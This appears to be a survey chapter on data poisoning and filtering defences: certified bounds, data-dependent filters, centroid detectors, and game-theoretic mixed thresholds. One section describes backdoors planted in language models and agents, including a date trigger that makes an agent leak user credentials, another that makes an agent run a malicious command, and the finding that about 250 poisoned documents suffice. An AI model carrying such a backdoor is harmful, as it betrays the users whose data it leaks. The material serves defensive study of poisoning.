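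Another approach is to split the data into many parts, train a separate model on each, and have the models vote. One poisoned example can then change at most one vote. This guarantee is strong, but the owner has to train and run all the models.

So far, exact answers are possible only for very small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the choice of poison, every training step and the final test as a single optimization problem. As in 2017, the solver bounds the worst-case damage from both sides, since any solution it finds is a working attack and any bound it proves is a certificate. The models were linear, with 80 to 320 training examples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels.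 Still, earlier methods could guarantee no accuracy above 0% on these problems.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how much poisoning a dataset can withstand before a chosen test example changes class. They prove that finding the exact amount is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so probably no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. They compute upper and lower bounds instead.

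### Does the share of poison matter, or the number?

In the one-number model, 30 poisoned points at distance 10 shift the average by 0.29 if there are 1,000 clean points, but by only 0.003 if there are 100,000. The poison's contribution to U(w) also shrinks as clean data grows, since ε multiplies the worst loss. If these models are right, an owner can dilute any fixed amount of poison by collecting more clean data.

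For backdoors in large language models, this seems to be wrong. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on models of every size they tested, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean data for two of the smaller models also made little difference. The number of poisoned documents did matter, since 100 weren't enough. When they fine-tuned an existing model, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the backdoor.

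In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs, although they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. They trained a software agent to leak the user's credentials when the date reached a certain year. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also leaked credentials without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

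A likely explanation is that clean data don't counteract a backdoor. Every clean point pulls the average back towards 0, but ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model learns nothing from it about how to respond to the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour, however many clean steps come in between.

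The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs varies between backdoors. Hu and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would make an agent run a malicious command and would survive several later stages of training on clean data. When they cut the poison from 0.1% of the training text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the fraction of test prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries fell from 20% to 1.4%. The backdoor barely worked, even with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share of the text, and the result doesn't show that the share matters. Hu and colleagues also trained only one model at the lower rate.

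Indiscriminate attacks, which the basic game models are about, may behave differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a (C here is a constant, not the clean data)

They prove that a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε. In the one-number model, for example, the clean loss rises by w², which is about ε²r² when ε is small. With a = 2, a tenth of the poison does only a hundredth of the damage. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so the damage depends on more than ε. Their comparisons at equal training length also can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples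 from the effect of their number, for the same reason as those of Hu and colleagues.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data can weaken an attack, but it can also strengthen it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that dilution can weaken a fine-tuning attack if the owner has enough trusted data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested poisoned examples meant to give a model a particular persona. In training sets of 5,000 examples, the persona almost never appeared when at least 60% were poisoned, but it became more common when clean examples of the same kind replaced some of the poison. Replacing poison with general instruction data didn't have this effect.

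For an owner worried about backdoors, then, ε is the wrong measure of the attacker's budget, and E should depend on how many poisoned examples survive the filter. This makes filtering harder. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker publishes 10,000, the filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them, whether the dataset contains a million documents or a billion. Souly and colleagues point out that collecting more text from the web may even help the attacker, because it gives them more places to plant the same 250 documents.

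## What if the filter is fitted to the data it must clean?

The courier firm could measure distances from 30 minutes because it had older records it trusted. A firm without such records has to estimate what is normal from the new data, which may include poison. A filter fitted this way is *data-dependent*. The attacker can look for poison that passes the filter, and can also use poison to shift the filter itself.

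Suppose the firm drops every record more than 10 minutes from the average of all eleven records it has received. The attacker enters 140, which raises that average to 42.7. The filter removes the false record, but it also removes all seven genuine town records, since the longest is only 32. Only the three village records remain, so w is 40 and the error is 7 minutes. When the firm measured distances from 30, no entry could cause an error of more than 1.18 minutes at the same threshold.

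Koh and colleagues leave out attacks that make the filter discard good data, and note that this omission favours the defender. Their filters are also less vulnerable to these attacks because they drop a fixed share of the examples (the 5% with the highest scores in each class) instead of everything beyond a fixed distance. If the courier firm dropped only the record furthest from the average, it would remove only the 140. But an attacker with two false records could enter 1,000 and 500. The filter would drop the 1,000 and keep the 500, and w would be about 75. A quota can remove all the poison only if it is at least as large as the number of poisoned examples, and a larger quota discards more genuine data.

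The firm would do better to measure distances from the median, the middle value. One false record can only put the median between 30 and 31, and the worst possible error at t = 10 is again 1.18 minutes. An equally robust centre is harder to find for examples with thousands of features.

### Why the certificate no longer works

For a fixed filter, Steinhardt and colleagues could compute a limit on the damage and an attack that nearly reached it. Their proof requires that if two sets of poison both pass the filter, a set made of half of each passes too. This always holds for a fixed filter, because each example passes or fails on its own, but it doesn't always hold for a data-dependent filter.

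In the earlier model, w is the average of the data and the clean points are centred on 0. Suppose ε = 0.3 and the filter removes every point more than 10 away from the average of all the data, including the poison. If the attacker puts all the poison at 13, the average moves to 0.3 × 13 / 1.3 = 3. The poison is then exactly 10 from the average, so it passes. It would also pass if it were all at −13. But if the attacker puts half the poison at 13 and half at −13, the average stays at 0 and the filter removes all the poison.

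The algorithm for fixed filters builds its attack by collecting the worst example from each round. Here it could alternate between 13 and −13 and end up with poison that doesn't pass the filter.

Steinhardt and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm to search in each round for the worst complete set of poison, because whether one example passes the filter depends on all the others. This search is hard in general. For a support vector machine with two classes, they show that the worst set needs at most four distinct examples, which makes the search manageable. Each round still gives an upper limit on the damage and a candidate attack, and both were often good in practice. But there is no longer a theorem guaranteeing that the best attack comes close to the limit.

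### How far can poison move the centre?

With all the poison at 13, w ends up at 3. A fixed filter at the same threshold would have limited it to 2.31. In general, the attacker can shift w by εt instead of εt / (1 + ε), provided the filter keeps all the clean points. When ε is small, the two shifts are almost the same.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, found the same limit, εt, for a detector that protects a web server and updates itself. The detector stores the average of past requests, called the centre, and rejects any request further than t from the centre. Whenever it accepts a request, it updates the centre. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that is currently too far away, so they send harmless requests that drag the centre towards the malicious one. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle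 and assume that the attacker always knows the centre. They prove that the attacker does best to place each harmless request at distance t from the current centre, in the direction of the malicious request.

How far this gets the attacker depends on what the detector remembers and on how much of the traffic the attacker controls. Let n be the number of requests the detector starts with and i the number of poisoned ones:

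| Detector's memory | Attacker's share of new requests | Furthest shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | all | t × ln(1 + i/n) |
| A fixed number of requests, n | all | t × i/n |
| A fixed number of requests, n | limited by ε | εt on average, however long the attack lasts |

If the detector keeps every request, each new one counts for less than the one before, and the attacker needs about 19n requests to move the centre by 3t. But a detector that never discards old requests can't adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. If it keeps only n requests, the attacker needs just 3n.

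Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps much more. Each poisoned request pushes the centre forward by t/n, and each genuine one pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of the distance it has already moved. With ε poisoned requests for every genuine one, the push and the pull balance when the centre has moved by εt. An attacker who sends 5% of the requests has ε = 0.053, and so can't expect to move the centre by more than 5.3% of t, however long the attack lasts.

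This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting every genuine request. But as the centre moves, the detector starts to reject genuine requests on the far side, and these no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit f on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds f, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and stops the updates. The average shift is then at most t(ε + f) / (1 − f). With f at 0.5%, the attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre by up to 5.8% of t instead of 5.3%.

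The theory was tested on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. Depending on the exploit, the attacker would need to supply about 5% to 15% of the traffic. For one exploit, the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker could easily supply that share of the traffic on a quiet website, but it would be difficult on a busy one.

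The courier firm's filter lacked this protection because it computed its average before rejecting anything. Kloft and Laskov's detector learns only from requests it has accepted, so a record like the 140 would never have entered the average. This works only if the detector starts with clean data.

### What happened to real classifiers

A small shift in a class average can do more damage to a classifier than these formulas suggest. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their experiments on images with sphere and slab filters that estimated the class centres from the poisoned data:

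| Dataset | Error without poison | Certified bound at ε = 30%, true centres | Error under attack at ε = 30%, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 10% | 22% |

With 5% poisoned data or less, both datasets could still be certified as safe. With 30%, the classifier for 1s and 7s was not much better than random guessing.

The slab filter was the weak point, because an attacker who moves one class average also turns the line along which the filter measures distances. Poison can then lie far outside the region that the true centres would have allowed, and the sphere filter alone is too loose to catch it. The averaging model has only one dimension, so the attacker has no line to turn, which is probably why the model predicts such a small gain.

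Few attackers can add 30% to a dataset, and Koh and colleagues consider 3% more realistic. They fitted each of their five filters to the poisoned data and let each one discard 5% of each class, more than the attacker added. Whichever filter the defender used, error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. It rose from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly changed on MNIST-1-7.

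The attacks combine two ideas because the filters have two weaknesses. A few examples can strongly affect some filters. The nearest-neighbour filter, for instance, looks for isolated examples, so poisoned examples placed close together make each other look normal. Koh and colleagues prove that, for the linear classifiers they study and a fixed filter with a convex feasible set, placing the poison close together doesn't make it less harmful. A few examples hardly affect other filters, such as the one that measures the distance to the class average, so the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that still pass them.

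The distance filter was essential because, without it, a single sufficiently extreme example can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter and the loss filter each lowered the error by a few points. The attacks would have worked just as well without the nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on the main directions of the data.

It would be natural to blame these failures on the fact that the attacker can move the filter, but at 3% this made little difference. On Enron, an attack that allowed for the filter's movement raised the error by only a few points more than one that ignored it. The class averages barely moved. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, by contrast, the same change raised the attack's effect from 1.1 points to 7.5. (The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues designed for this case did far more damage.)

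A better estimate of the centre would therefore help against an attacker with a large budget, but it would not have made the filter work on Enron. The feasible set there allowed too many harmful examples, as it did on IMDB with the true centres. A defender has to change what the filter measures as well as where it is centred.

*Sever* (2018) describes a filter fitted to the data it must clean. It repeatedly trains a model and removes the examples that pull the model hardest in a shared direction. On Enron, error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks generated by Koh and colleagues' method, but was substantially higher for the other six. All the attacks came from one method, so an attack designed against this filter might do better.

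### Learning what is normal from a corrupted sample

The designers of all these filters picked a scoring rule and then found out how much damage an attacker could do. For a simple enough detector, one can derive the best rule. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) does this for a defender who must decide whether a new sequence of symbols came from a known source, such as a particular device.

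The defender knows the genuine source only through a training sample of its output. The game then goes as follows:

- The attacker adds fake symbols to the training sample and shuffles it, so that the defender can't tell which ones are fake. The defender knows only how many there may be.
- The attacker takes a sequence from a different source, an impostor, and may alter it within some limit.
- The defender compares the frequencies of the symbols in the new sequence with those in the training sample, and accepts or rejects the sequence.

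The attacker wants the defender to accept the impostor, and the defender wants to reject it, so the game is zero-sum. But the defender must keep the probability of rejecting a genuine sequence of k symbols to at most 2^(−λk), where the defender chooses λ. This limit must hold for every possible genuine source and every way of corrupting the sample.

Let T be the frequencies in the training sample and V those in the new sequence. The best rule for long sequences is to accept if there is any Q for which:

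h(V, (1 + ε)T − εQ) ≤ λ

Q is a guess at the frequencies among the fakes, and (1 + ε)T − εQ is what remains of the sample after the defender removes those fakes. The function h measures how poorly two sets of frequencies fit a common source, and it is 0 when they are identical. In effect, the defender sanitizes the sample in whatever way makes the new sequence look most genuine.

The false-alarm limit forces the defender to be this lenient. If some set of fakes could explain the mismatch, the new sequence may be genuine, and a defender who rejects such sequences will break the limit for some source. Barni and Tondi prove that, for long sequences, any rule that meets the limit must accept everything this rule accepts, so no permitted rule can catch more impostors, whatever the attacker does.

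A strategy is *dominated* if another one does at least as well against every move by the opponent, and better against some. Here all the defender's other rules are dominated, so a rational defender discards them. The attacker then picks the best corruption against the one rule that remains. This leaves a single solution, in which neither side randomizes.

The earlier game with a loose and a strict filter had no such solution, because the best balance between losing genuine data and letting poison through depended on the attacker's move. Barni and Tondi instead set a fixed limit on how much genuine data the defender may reject, so the defender no longer has to balance the two and rejects as much as the limit allows.

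### How much poison blinds the detector

Suppose the genuine source produces 1s 70% of the time and 0s otherwise, while the impostor produces 1s only 30% of the time. The training sample has 1,000 genuine symbols, 700 of them 1s. The attacker adds 400 fake 0s, so the defender sees 700 of each and knows that up to 400 are fake. If the fakes are 0s, the genuine source produces 70% 1s, but if the fakes are 1s, it produces 300 in 1,000, or 30%, the same as the impostor. The defender can't tell from the sample which is true, so it has to accept the impostor.

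With only 200 fake 0s, the defender would see 700 1s and 500 0s. Removing 200 1s would leave 50% 1s, well above the impostor's 30%. The defender would then be able to detect the impostor from a long enough sequence.

Barni and Tondi define the *blinding corruption level* as the smallest share of fakes that makes the two sources indistinguishable. Let d be the share of one source's output that would have to change to match the other's frequencies, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 here. An attacker who adds fakes needs ε = d to reach this level, so fakes make up d / (1 + d), or 28.6%, of the whole training sample. Collecting more data doesn't help the defender if the attacker can keep the same ratio of fakes.

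An attacker who can replace genuine symbols needs fewer fakes. In a sample of 1,000, the attacker only has to turn 200 of the 700 1s into 0s. The defender again sees equal numbers, and can't rule out a source with 300 1s where the attacker turned 200 0s into 1s. The blinding level for replacement is d/2, or 20%. (Barni and Tondi print 10% for this example, but their general formula gives 20%.) Each replacement adds a fake and removes a genuine symbol, so when there are few fakes, replacing is about twice as powerful as adding.

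Below the blinding level, the attacker also has to disguise the impostor's sequence. The *security margin* is the largest average change per symbol at which the defender can still tell the sources apart. For 0s and 1s, the average change is the share of symbols that the attacker changes. With a clean training sample, the margin is d, because an impostor who turns 40% of the symbols from 0 to 1 matches the genuine source. The margin falls to d − ε if the attacker adds fakes to the sample, and to d − 2s if the attacker replaces a share s of it.

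| | Attacker adds fakes | Attacker replaces genuine symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding level, as a share of the training sample | 28.6% | 20% |
| Security margin with no fakes | 40% | 40% |
| Security margin when 10% of the sample is fake | 28.9% | 20% |

In practice, the attacker may have to corrupt the training sample before seeing the sequence it must disguise. Barni and Tondi show that, for long sequences, this restriction doesn't change which sources the defender can tell apart, because the attacker can predict the frequencies in a long sequence from its source.

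The defender's knowledge of ε matters more. Suppose the defender allows for 400 fakes in a sample of 1,400 when there are none. The sample has 980 1s, and if the defender removes 400 of them as fakes, 58% of the remaining symbols are 1s. The defender then accepts an impostor that produces 1s 58% of the time, even though the impostor has poisoned nothing. If the defender instead allows for no fakes when there are 400, half the symbols in the sample are 1s, and the defender infers that the genuine source produces 1s half the time. The defender then rejects long genuine sequences because 70% of their symbols are 1s.

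## Why is one fixed threshold rarely an equilibrium, and what replaces it?

In Ou and Samavi's game, the attacker chooses r and the defender chooses t at the same time. The defender loses E(r) + Γ(t) if the poison passes the filter, and Γ(t) alone if it doesn't. Distances run from 0, the centre of the genuine data, to 1, the furthest away that an example can be, so t = 1 means no filter. E rises with r, and Γ falls as t rises.

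### The cycle of best responses

Suppose that E(r) = r and Γ(t) = 1 − t, and that both sides move in steps of 0.1. There is no filter at first, so the attacker puts the poison at 1. The defender can either tighten the filter just enough to catch the poison, or put up with the poison and keep all the genuine data:

| Poison at r | Loss if the defender sets t just inside r | Loss with no filter | Defender's best response |
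|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | t = 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | t = 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | t = 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | t = 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | t = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | no filter |

Each time the defender tightens the filter, the attacker moves the poison to the new threshold, and the defender tightens again. When the poison reaches 0.5, filtering it out would do more harm, through the loss of genuine data, than the poison itself does. The defender then drops the filter, the attacker goes back to 1, and the cycle starts again.

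Smaller steps don't help. If E and Γ change smoothly, at least one player wants to move from any pair of choices:

- If the poison is inside the threshold (r < t), the attacker can do more damage by moving it out to t.
- If it is exactly at the threshold (r = t), the defender can tighten the filter by a hair, which removes all the poison and almost no genuine data.
- If it is outside the threshold (r > t), the defender can loosen the filter almost to r and recover genuine data without letting the poison in.

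### When a single threshold is stable

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Ou and Samavi claim to prove that the game has no pure equilibrium, but in their proposition they call one only "very unlikely". The proof leaves one case open, which they dismiss as too rare to matter in practice. Ou restated the result in the 2020 thesis. Let r₀ be the distance within which poison does no harm, and t₀ the threshold below which tightening makes the defender worse off. A pure equilibrium can exist only if r₀ = t₀, so that the attacker stops gaining from attacking and the defender stops gaining from tightening at the same distance.

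Suppose all genuine examples lie within 0.5 of the centre, and poison within 0.5 of it is harmless. If the defender sets t = 0.5, the filter removes no genuine examples and the attacker can gain nothing.

The courier firm's equilibrium at t = 10 doesn't meet this condition, because the attacker's entry does harm there. Ou's proof assumes that a defender who tolerates the poison does best to switch the filter off, but for the courier firm t = 10 is just as good, because no genuine record lies further out. The condition is therefore reliable only when genuine records become gradually rarer with distance.

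In Ou's own experiments, the best strategy was a single threshold for four of the ten combinations of filter and dataset. Two of these used the loss-based filter that had made the attack almost harmless. Another used a filter shaped like an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions where the genuine data vary little. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, neither side seemed to have an incentive to change its strategy when this filter removed about 30% of the data. These results come from fitted curves, so some of the four may be narrow mixtures, but "very unlikely" still looks too strong.

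Pure equilibria are also common when the players decide only whether to act. Suppose attacks in the vehicle game of Sagduyu and colleagues succeed 60% of the time without the defense and 10% with it, as in the earlier invented example. The players mix only if attacking costs between 0.1 and 0.6 and defending costs less than 0.5. If attacking costs less than 0.1, the attacker always attacks, and the defender either always defends or never does, depending on the cost of defending. The threshold game still cycles even though attacking has no cost, because the attacker can also choose how far out to put the poison.

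### Deriving the mixture

Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover this game because the game has infinitely many moves and its loss jumps at r = t. Some zero-sum games with such jumps have no value. In a 1957 example, one player can guarantee a payoff of at most 1/3, while the other can't hold it below 3/7. Ou and Samavi use a 1999 theorem by Reny on discontinuous games to show that the threshold game does have an equilibrium, which one can also find directly.

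Start with the defender, who draws t at random. Poison at distance r does damage E(r) if it survives, so the attacker expects:

E(r) × P(t ≥ r)

The attacker can ignore Γ, which doesn't depend on r. If this product were higher at one distance than at the others, the attacker would put all the poison there, and the defender would want to respond. So the product has to be the same at every distance that the attacker uses. Call the strictest threshold in the mixture a. Poison at a always survives, so the product there is E(a), and therefore:

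P(t ≥ r) = E(a) / E(r), for r between a and 1

Poison closer in than a also always survives, but it does less damage than E(a).

Ou and Samavi prove this condition for the defender. They don't work out how the attacker should mix, but the same reasoning gives the answer. Suppose that the attacker draws r with probability density f(r), and that the defender is thinking of loosening the filter slightly at t. This recovers genuine data at a rate of −Γ′(t), the slope of Γ with its sign reversed, and lets in additional poison that does damage at a rate of E(t)f(t). The defender is indifferent if the two are equal:

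f(r) = −Γ′(r) / E(r)

The probabilities must add up to 1, and this determines a:

∫ from a to 1 of [ −Γ′(r) / E(r) ] dr = 1

If the defender sets t = a, essentially no poison gets through, and the loss is Γ(a), from discarded genuine data. All the other thresholds in the mixture must give the same expected loss, so Γ(a) is the value of the game. Under the mixed strategy, E(a) of this expected loss comes from poison and Γ(a) − E(a) from discarded genuine data.

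If Γ measures the share of genuine examples that the filter removes, then −Γ′(r) is the density of genuine data at distance r. The formula for f then means that the attacker matches the distribution of genuine data beyond a, but uses less poison where each example does more damage. In the detection game of Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker similarly mimics ordinary behaviour among the most rewarding attacks, but does not adjust for damage. The difference probably comes from their payoffs. A caught attacker keeps the reward and incurs a fixed penalty, so the defender gains no more from catching a large attack than a small one.

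A single threshold is almost good enough when E is close to zero at a and rises steeply beyond it. In the defender's formula, E(a)/E(r) then quickly becomes tiny, so nearly all the draws fall close to a. This may have happened with Ou's loss-based filter.

### A worked example

Now let E(r) = r and Γ(t) = c(1 − t). These functions are invented, and they are linear to keep the integral easy. The number c is the cost of discarding all the genuine data, compared with a cost of 1 for poison at the very edge. The attacker's density is c/r, so the condition on a becomes c × ln(1/a) = 1, which gives:

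a = e^(−1/c), with a value of c(1 − e^(−1/c))

If the defender has to publish a single threshold, the attacker puts the poison exactly there and the loss is t + c(1 − t). The table compares the best such threshold with the mixture:

| c | Strictest threshold in the mixture, a | Loss from the best published threshold | Expected loss from the mixture | Chance of no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 (at t = 0) | 0.432 | 13.5% |
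| 1 | 0.368 | 1 (at any t) | 0.632 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 0.607 | 1 (at t = 1) | 0.787 | 60.7% |

Randomizing helps most at c = 1, where a defender with a single threshold has no good option. The defender can do reasonably well without randomizing by filtering nearly everything when losing genuine data matters little, or by filtering nothing when it matters a lot.

The defender can draw a threshold by picking a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting t = a/u, or t = 1 if a/u exceeds 1. At c = 1, half the draws give a threshold between 0.368 and 0.736. Another 13% fall between 0.736 and 1, and the remaining 36.8% give t = 1, which switches the filter off.

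The defender can leave the data unfiltered more than a third of the time because the attacker doesn't know when this will happen. Poison at 1 does the most damage if it survives, but it survives only 36.8% of the time, so its expected damage is 0.368. Poison at 0.5 survives 73.6% of the time and has the same expected damage. Switching the filter off less often would not reduce the expected damage from poison at 0.5 unless the defender also made the other thresholds stricter, which would remove more genuine data.

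At c = 1, randomizing adds no risk compared with publishing a threshold, because the worst possible loss is 1 and any single published threshold guarantees that loss. At c = 0.5, randomizing does add risk, because publishing t = 0 guarantees a loss of 0.5, while an unlucky draw from the mixture can produce a loss of 1. All these figures assume that the attacker never learns the draw.

Economists had already solved the case c = 1 as a pricing problem. A seller sets a price r without knowing the buyer's limit t, the most the buyer will pay. A higher price earns more, but only if the buyer accepts it, just as poison further out does more damage, but only if it passes the filter. The seller wants to minimize regret, the gap between the buyer's limit and the money earned, and the defender's loss is 1 minus this regret. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives the solution, which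 goes back to Bergemann and Schlag in 2008. With the highest possible limit set to 1, the seller draws a price between 1/e and 1 with density 1/r, which is the attacker's mixture at c = 1. In the worst case for the seller, the buyer's limit is at least r with probability 1/(er), which is the defender's mixture.

*Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) studies a more general problem in which the seller compares the revenue with a fraction λ of the ideal. With a single buyer whose limit could be as low as 0, this problem is the threshold game with c = λ, for c up to 1.

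### Why not use a threshold in the middle?

Randomizing can leave the defender with a smaller loss than one moderate threshold. At c = 1, a filter fixed at t = 0.75 loses 0.25 in genuine data. A coin toss between t = 0.5 and no filter loses the same amount on average. Against the fixed filter, the attacker can put poison at 0.75, for a total loss of 1. Against the coin toss, the attacker can put poison either at 0.5, where it always survives, or at 1, where it survives half the time. Both options do an expected damage of 0.5, so the expected total loss is 0.75.

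Engineers who find that a middle threshold performs badly often replace it with a random choice between a stricter and a looser one, and treat the result as a better middle threshold. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný point out in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that this standard machine learning technique is valid only when the data don't react. An attacker who does react will aim at one of the two thresholds actually in use, so the defender's losses have to be recalculated.

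Their own game is close to Ou and Samavi's. In their running example, an intruder chooses how many passwords to try per second, and the defender chooses the rate that triggers an inspection. An intruder who exceeds that rate pays a penalty, so the game isn't zero-sum.

### Solving a game with a few thresholds

Measurements of E and Γ rarely yield simple formulas. The defender can instead pick a short list of thresholds and calculate the best probabilities for them with *linear programming*, a standard method for minimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives the general method for zero-sum games.

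Take c = 1 and three thresholds: 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The attacker needs to consider only the same three distances. Poison at 0.6, for instance, survives exactly when poison at 0.7 does, but it does less damage. The defender's losses are:

| | t = 0.4 | t = 0.7 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0.4** | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **r = 0.7** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **r = 1** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities of the three thresholds, and v the most that the attacker can make the defender lose on average. The linear program is:

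minimize v, subject to

1.0q₁ + 0.7q₂ + 0.4q₃ ≤ v

0.6q₁ + 1.0q₂ + 0.7q₃ ≤ v

0.6q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 1.0q₃ ≤ v

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 1, and no probability is negative

Each of the first three constraints covers one of the attacker's moves. In the solution, the defender uses 0.4 with probability 42.9%, 0.7 with probability 17.1% and no filter with probability 40%, which gives v = 0.709.

The attacker has a matching program, which maximizes the expected loss the poison is guaranteed to cause whatever threshold the defender uses. Its solution puts the poison at 0.4, 0.7 and 1 with probabilities of 27.1%, 42.9% and 30%, and the expected loss is again 0.709. Von Stengel explains that each program is the other's *dual*, so their optimal values must be equal. This proves von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games.

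The three thresholds in this example aren't the best possible three. The defender would do slightly better with 4/9, 2/3 and 1, for a loss of 0.704. With n well-chosen thresholds, the loss at c = 1 works out as 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n:

| Number of thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

A second threshold achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in the defender's loss, and a third raises that to 80%, but no finite number of thresholds brings the loss down to 0.632. Lisý and colleagues prove that some versions of their game also have no optimal finite number, because each new threshold lets the defender reduce the loss a little further.

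They also calculate how fine a grid the defender needs. If Δ is the largest change in any of the defender's costs between neighbouring thresholds, some mixture on the grid comes within 2Δ of the best possible result for a defender who commits first. For costs between 0 and 1 with fairly simple shapes, about 120 thresholds are enough to keep the error below 5%.

The defender can often rule out some thresholds before solving the game. Lisý and colleagues note that a rational defender never uses a threshold that loses more from discarding genuine data alone than the best single threshold loses under attack. At c = 2, for example, a defender who doesn't filter loses at most 1. Any threshold below 0.5 loses more than that in genuine data alone, so the defender can rule it out.

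Zero-sum games are much easier to solve than general-sum ones. The game of Lisý and colleagues is general-sum because a detected attacker is penalized, so one linear program isn't enough to solve it. Finding every Nash equilibrium took up to an hour with only 14 thresholds, although another method found a single equilibrium with 100 thresholds in under a minute. When the defender committed to a strategy first, a series of linear programs solved the game with 100 thresholds in about ten seconds.

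### Ou and Samavi's algorithm

A linear program keeps the thresholds fixed and finds their probabilities. Ou and Samavi fix only the number of thresholds, n, and let the algorithm move them. The defender supplies estimates of Γ, of the damage that one poisoned example does at each distance, and of N, the number of poisoned examples to expect. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose n starting thresholds.
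2. Calculate the probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between them, using the condition that E(t) × P(threshold ≥ t) is the same for each.
3. Calculate the defender's expected loss. Since the attacker is indifferent, the damage from the poison is simply N times the damage from one example at the strictest threshold. Add the average of Γ over the mixture.
4. Move all the thresholds slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and go back to step 2 until the loss stops falling.

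(The stopping test printed in both the paper and the thesis seems to be the wrong way round. As written, the loop would keep running after the loss had settled.)

With c = 1 and n = 3, this method should arrive at the thresholds 4/9, 2/3 and 1. It finds only the defender's mixture, but in a zero-sum game that is all the defender needs. Because it improves its answer in small steps, it could get stuck at thresholds that are only locally optimal. A linear program on a fine grid avoids this problem.

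Ou and Samavi ran the algorithm with up to five thresholds on the Spambase emails. Beyond three, the computation took much longer and the model's accuracy hardly changed, which fits the pattern in the invented example. They describe each filter by the share of the data it removes:

| Number of thresholds | Share of data removed (probability) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% (51.2%), 15.7% (48.8%) |
| 3 | 5.8% (33.3%), 9.4% (33.3%), 16.3% (33.4%) |

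These two mixtures are hard to reconcile. In the first, poison at the edge of the loosest filter survives 51.2% of the time, so the attacker is indifferent only if it does 1.95 times as much damage as poison that passes both filters. In the second, it survives a third of the time, so it must do three times as much damage as poison that passes all three. The strictest filters are almost the same, at 15.7% and 16.3%. Unless the damage from poison that passes every filter falls by about a third between those two values, at least one of the mixtures doesn't make the attacker indifferent. The algorithm may have stopped too early, or the two runs may have used different estimates of E.

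### What the derivation assumes

Ou and Samavi let the attacker spread the poison over several distances, and they calculate the total damage by adding up the effects at each distance. If the effects do add up, spreading the poison gives the attacker the same expected damage as putting it all at one randomly chosen distance. But suppose the first few poisoned examples do most of the harm. The attacker can then put half the poison near the centre, where it always survives, and half at the edge. Each half does more than half the damage that a full batch would do at the same distance, so the defender's mixed strategy has a higher expected loss than the calculated value.

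With a backdoor the opposite can happen. Too few surviving examples may have no effect, so the attacker does best to keep the poison together. The calculated value is still a valid limit on the defender's loss, provided that E measures the effect of the whole batch.

The derivation also assumes that examples lie on a single scale and do more damage the further out they are. This doesn't hold for some filters, such as Curie, which Ou tested. Curie groups the examples into clusters and scores each example by its distance from the others in its cluster, with a penalty for neighbours that have a different label. An attacker can pack the poison together far from the genuine data, where it forms its own cluster and gets a low score. No threshold stops this attack, so Ou's game for Curie considers only poison that joins existing clusters.

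For the detection problem, Dritsoula and colleagues allow the defender any rule for sorting attackers from ordinary users, and prove that the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward. In the threshold game, this suggests scoring examples by the damage they could do instead of by how unusual they look, though an owner would first have to know what the attacker wants.

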